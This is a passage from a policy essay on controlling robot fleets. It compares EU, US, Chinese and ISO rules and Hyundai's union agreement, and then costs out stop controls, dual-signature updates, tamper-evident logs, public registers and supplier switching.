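The Machinery Regulation deals most directly with control of a robot. Most machines need an emergency stop, and their control systems must withstand foreseeable attacks. For five years after each upload of safety software to a machine already sold, makers must also be able to show authorities which version they installed. After an accident, inspectors could therefore check whether an update had changed the software that stops the robot when someone comes close.

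An independent body must examine a machine if a learning system performs one of its safety functions, such as detecting people and stopping the robot's arm. If ordinary programmed rules stop the arm and a trained model only decides how to grip a cup, the maker can usually do the assessment. Makers therefore have a reason to separate the safety system from the main model, which also makes it less likely that one fault will disable both. But even with a separate safety system, the main model could still cause an injury, for example by making the robot drop a heavy box on someone's foot.

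The Cyber Resilience Act covers most products that contain software and connect to a device or network. Since September 2026, makers have had to give an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a weakness in their product. From December 2027, they must normally provide free security updates for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. They must also keep security updates separate from new features where technically feasible, so a hospital could repair a security hole without accepting a new model that changes how its robots behave. A maker that shuts down has to warn authorities and users, but customers may still be left with robots that nobody updates.

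The AI Act adds duties for high-risk uses, which can include software that assigns tasks to workers based on their behaviour. A warehouse system that ranks human pickers and directs robots could count as high-risk. Some prohibitions already apply, including one that generally bars employers from using robots to infer workers' emotions from their faces. Breaking this rule can lead to a fine of up to 7 per cent of worldwide turnover.

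Perlo and colleagues complained in 2025 that the AI Act and the machinery rules overlap confusingly. The 2026 amendments delayed the high-risk duties to the dates Liu gives, and were also meant to regulate more of the AI in machinery through the machinery rules. Robot makers still can't be sure which AI Act duties they will have to meet directly.

Fines based on turnover affect large owners much more than fixed amounts would. A company with worldwide sales of €80 billion could owe up to €2 billion under the Cyber Resilience Act. Authorities rarely impose the maximum, and they must first discover the breach. They can also order a recall, which may cost more than a fine if a company has to collect 10,000 robots from its customers.

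Perlo and colleagues want mandatory testing and certification for embodied AI, and clearer rules on who is liable for harm. The EU has partly clarified liability. Its new product-liability rules cover products first sold from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product and keep makers liable for defects in updates they control. A maker that installs a faulty model three years after the sale can't avoid liability because the buyer owns the robot. The rules don't solve a problem Liu describes, which is that the company that controls a model may be far from the place where it causes harm. Liu therefore proposes assigning responsibility according to who controls each part of the system.

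### Standards for machines that can fall over

Safety laws usually set a goal, and technical standards give ways to meet it. The international standards body ISO revised its main standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, in 2025, and has another, ISO 13482, for robots that assist people. Both are useful to humanoid makers, but neither fully solves the problem of humanoids falling when they lose power.

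Cutting the motor current is usually safe with a fixed arm, but a 70-kilogram humanoid might need to kneel first, which takes a few seconds and requires working motors. A standard would have to define how long kneeling may take, how far away people must be and what happens if the knee has failed. ISO has been developing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that need active control to stay upright.

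China introduced a national system of standards for humanoid robots and embodied AI in 2026. According to Liu, it sets priorities in six areas but does not require regular reports on where companies use robots or how the robots affect work. Standards can reduce the risk that a robot injures someone, but they do not usually limit how many robots one owner may control.

Standards can also favour large companies, which can afford to send engineers to the committees and test their machines early. If a standard required one company's patented method for making a robot kneel, competitors might have to pay for a licence. A standard that specified the result, such as a limit on the force of a robot's fall, would leave more room for different designs.

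### American limits on foreign-made robots

The United States has a binding rule on foreign robots, although it protects national security more than physical safety. On 28 July 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) added foreign-produced mobile robots to its Covered List, so new models of these robots can't get the authorisation they need for import or sale. The rule covers all foreign countries, including American allies, according to an FCC fact sheet (2026).

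The FCC's Covered List entry for advanced robotic devices applies to connected ground robots above 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms) that have sensors and can work at a distance from their operator. Mondaq's *FCC Adds Advanced Robotic Devices To The Covered List* (2026) explains that a robot counts as foreign unless a company makes it in the United States and domestic parts exceed 65 per cent of the cost of its components. The threshold rises to 75 per cent in 2029. If a company assembles a humanoid in Texas from $20,000 of parts, including $8,000 of imported motors and gears, domestic parts make up 60 per cent of the cost, so the robot counts as foreign even if its owner is American.

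Officials had evidence of security problems. The National Law Review's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) reports that a remote user gained access to thousands of foreign-made robots in American homes, perhaps as many as 7,000. The Hacker News' *FCC Blocks New Foreign-Produced Robots and Power Inverters Over Cyber Risks* (2026) describes another weakness that let researchers take over several Unitree models, in an attack that could spread between nearby robots by Bluetooth. These cases justify security requirements, but a robot's place of manufacture is only a rough guide to its security, since an American robot with a badly protected password could be just as easy to take over.

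The rule also does not affect a large part of the market. Companies can keep selling robot models that are already authorised, and people can keep using the robots they own. The definition excludes fixed industrial arms, cars and drones. The test for domestic production is based on where a robot is made and what its parts cost, so an American-built robot could apparently run a Chinese AI model that the robot's maker had downloaded for free.

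Older robots can still receive updates that fix security problems or keep them compatible with other software. The Hacker News reports that the FCC's waiver for such updates lasts until at least 1 January 2029. A supplier might therefore struggle to add major new abilities to robots already in use, which would limit its power over them. Customers could suffer if the waiver ended and suppliers could no longer fix security holes.

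Makers can ask the Department of War to approve a foreign robot, so the government has a lot of discretion over who may compete. Chinese makers ship almost all humanoids, and Boston Dynamics has argued before Congress that their low prices could drive American companies out of the market. The listing may help several American makers survive. But if only one or two can offer a good humanoid, their customers will have less choice than before.

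The FCC's action does not affect what the federal government buys. Senators have proposed a separate bill, the American Security Robotics Act, that would ban it from buying ground robots from companies linked to China or other countries the United States considers adversaries.

China's export controls, due to begin on 29 December, will cover products including some robot hands and legged robots that weigh at least 80 kilograms or can reach 20 kilometres an hour, according to *China nu mai vrea ca unii dintre cei mai avansați roboți* (2026), a Romanian article based on AP reporting. Most two-legged humanoids will not need a licence.

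### Hyundai's agreement with its workers

Workers can limit an owner's plans without a new law if the company still needs their labor. When Hyundai announced it would put Atlas humanoids on its production lines, its South Korean union said it would reject robots introduced without workers' agreement, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Hyundai Motor wage talks end in tentative deal*. The dispute became part of the 2026 wage talks, in which the union also sought larger bonuses, later retirement and job protection.

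The union went on strike for a total of 60 hours. Its full-day strike on 21 August was the first in ten years. Because Hyundai runs two shifts, production stopped for 120 hours, and the industry estimated that the company lost about 55,200 vehicles and more than 2.3 trillion won in sales. The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new vehicle production* (2026) gives a lower estimate of more than 1 trillion won. Both are larger than Boston Dynamics' loss in the first nine months of the year, though lost sales aren't the same as lost profit.

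Hyundai and its union reached a tentative agreement on 25 August. Hyundai promised to share information about new projects and how it would carry them out, according to The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (2026). It also agreed to discuss employment when it introduces new businesses, according to a Reuters report based on the text (The Straits Times' *Hyundai Motor's union reaches tentative wage deal, averting more strikes*). Hyundai will hire 200 production workers in the second half of 2027 and another 300 in 2028. Of the union members who voted, 61.55 per cent approved the deal, according to The Straits Times' *Hyundai Motor's South Korean union approves wage deal* (2026).

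The union accepted that robotics and AI are essential to Hyundai's future, and it did not get a veto over robots. Hyundai can apparently introduce them after sharing information and holding talks. The agreement still makes it harder to do so without warning, and the union can use the talks to ask for retraining or a slower schedule. The cost of the strikes gives Hyundai a reason to take those requests seriously.

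It's hard to tell how much of the strike was about robots. Many workers may have joined mainly for higher bonuses, and the final deal includes a pay rise, a bonus of 400 per cent of monthly base pay and company shares. The first Atlas robots are also due to start work in Georgia, where the South Korean union can't stop production. If they work well there, Hyundai could move more production to the United States.

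A strike would cost Hyundai less once robots did most assembly work, so the union would do better to negotiate lasting rights before the robots arrive.

### How the limits compare

| Limit | Whom it binds | Who checks | After a breach | After a sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind ethics board | Google | The board, in private | Not public | Began as a condition of the sale |
| Google's 2018 weapons pledge | Google | Google | Protests and bad publicity | Google withdrew it without a sale |
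| Robot makers' 2022 pledge | Its signatories | Each signatory | No stated penalty | A new parent company has not promised anything |
| White House accord | Six AI companies | Internal teams and auditors the companies choose | No stated penalty | A buyer could abandon it |
| EU product laws | Makers, importers and sellers | National authorities | Fines, recalls or sales bans | Still apply |
| American robot listing | Makers and importers of new foreign-produced models | FCC | No legal sale | Still applies, unless production moves |
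| Hyundai labour agreement | Hyundai Motor | The union | Complaints, lawsuits or strikes | Depends on labour law and the terms of sale |

The binding rules last longer than the promises, which are easy to abandon, but they mostly deal with accidents, hacking and trade. The promises deal more directly with how owners may use robots. None of the seven fully settles who can command an entire fleet, though the EU's rules on stops, software records and tampering come closest.

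### Stop controls and shared approval

Five measures could divide control of a robot fleet between its owner and others. Suppose a company rents 1,000 delivery robots to a group of 20 hospitals, runs the AI model that controls them in its own data centre, and can update every robot. The costs below are rough assumptions for comparing the measures, not market prices.

The simplest measure gives each hospital its own way to stop the robots. A transmitter in the building sends a permission signal every second, and a small circuit in each robot checks for it. If the signal is missing for three seconds, the robot lowers its load and stops, whatever orders the company sends. The equipment costs $300 per robot and $5,000 per hospital, for a total of $400,000, or an average of $400 per robot.

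The company could defeat this measure by building the stop control into its ordinary software and removing it in the next update. The stop circuit therefore has to work separately from the main computer, and nobody should be able to reprogram it over the network. The company might also discourage staff from using the control by charging hospitals a large fee for every minute of interruption. A broken transmitter would stop all the robots in one hospital, including those carrying urgent medicines, so the hospital would need a spare transmitter.

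Under the second measure, large changes need approval from two organisations. Each robot accepts new software only with digital signatures from both the company and the hospitals' representative. A shared gateway counts ordinary commands and requires the second signature if they affect more than 50 robots in a day. If each signing key has a 2 per cent chance of being stolen in a year and the two are protected separately, the chance of both being stolen that year is 0.04 per cent.

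Someone has to be available day and night to approve urgent repairs. Covering all 168 hours of the week takes about five employees. At $80,000 each, they cost $400,000 a year, or $400 per robot in a fleet of 1,000. If the same five people could serve 20 similar fleets, the service might cost only $20 per robot. These employees could not tell what a new model will do by reading its millions or billions of numbers, so they would mostly check test results. If they approved every update without looking, the second signature would still stop some thieves, but not the owner.

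An owner could get around the two-signature rule by staying below the threshold with orders to 49 robots a day, appointing its own subsidiary as the second organisation or keeping a secret key for emergencies. A merger could also put both signatures under one company, so the contract should require a replacement if the second organisation loses its independence. Local stop controls should not need a second signature, because a nurse whose hand is trapped in a robot cannot wait five minutes for approval.

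### Logs and public registers

Inspectors could learn who gave an order if the robots logged each command with its time, sender and software version. The logs would not include camera images. If each robot produced 2 megabytes an hour and worked 16 hours a day, a fleet of 1,000 would generate 32 gigabytes a day, or about 12 terabytes a year. Storing the logs would cost a few thousand dollars a year. Two inspectors might cost $200,000, or $200 per robot, though they could probably check several fleets.

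To stop the owner from rewriting the logs, software can calculate a short code from each entry and the previous entry's code. The owner sends the last code to the inspectors every evening. If someone later changes an order logged on Tuesday, all the codes after it change and no longer match those the inspectors have.

This method proves that nobody changed an existing entry, but not that the owner recorded every order. An owner could send secret commands through another connection or label them all "maintenance". Inspectors could compare the logs with a separate count of messages from the hospitals' own network. The logs could also reveal when employees take breaks or which patients receive certain medicines, so inspectors should see personal details only when they need them.

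A public register of robot fleets would help people who don't work with the robots. It could list each fleet's size, its legal owner, the person who controls the owner's votes, the supplier of the AI model and everyone who can install updates. Liu similarly proposes regular reports on where embodied AI systems work, what tasks they take over and how this affects employment. None of the laws and standards that Liu compares requires such reports.

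A register could show concentration that ordinary market shares don't. If five companies each operate 20 per cent of a city's robots, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index for operators is 5 × 20² = 2,000. But if four of them use the same model, that model's share is 80 per cent and the index for models is 80² + 20² = 6,800. A city that knew this could require a different model for its next fleet.

Filling in the register would take a company a few days a year, and the government would have to pay for an office to check the entries. An owner could use shell companies to hide what it owns, or list one shared model under five different names, so officials would need the power to demand contracts and technical records. They should also keep exact locations private, because a public list would help thieves and saboteurs.

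### The right to change model supplier

The hospitals would depend less on one company if they could replace its model. To do that, they would need a documented way to send movement commands to the robots, permission to install other software and a copy of the recordings from their own buildings. The EU's Data Act already lets users of connected products obtain much of the data they generate and requires cloud providers to help customers switch providers, but it does not guarantee that another model will work in the same robot.

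Training a replacement model may be cheaper than testing it. If the hospitals' robots do ten tasks and the model needs 130 two-minute examples of each, as many as in the LingBot-VLA experiment, recording them would take about 43 hours. But to be 95 per cent confident that the new model seriously injures someone less than once in 100,000 hours, the hospitals need about 300,000 hours of operation without such an injury. At $10 an hour for supervision, this would cost $3 million, or $3,000 per robot. The hospitals could share the cost with others that use the same robot and model.

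The robot maker can make switching harder by accepting only software that it has digitally signed. It could also cancel the warranty, charge a high fee for access to the motors or let its own model use sensors that competitors' models can't. A useful law would have to cover these practices. But the maker could fairly object if it remained responsible for accidents caused by someone else's model. Under the EU's machinery rules, anyone who substantially changes a machine in a way its maker did not foresee can take on the maker's duties, so the hospitals might become responsible for the robots' safety.

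All the figures are based on a customer that is independent of the robot maker. Amazon operates its own warehouse robots, and Hyundai plans to use Atlas in its own factories. If the same company makes, updates and uses the robots, the customer's ability to stop them or right to change supplier gives no outsider any control. The second signature would have to come from a public authority, an independent safety organisation or workers' representatives. Hyundai's union might do this in South Korea, but its current agreement entitles it only to information and talks.
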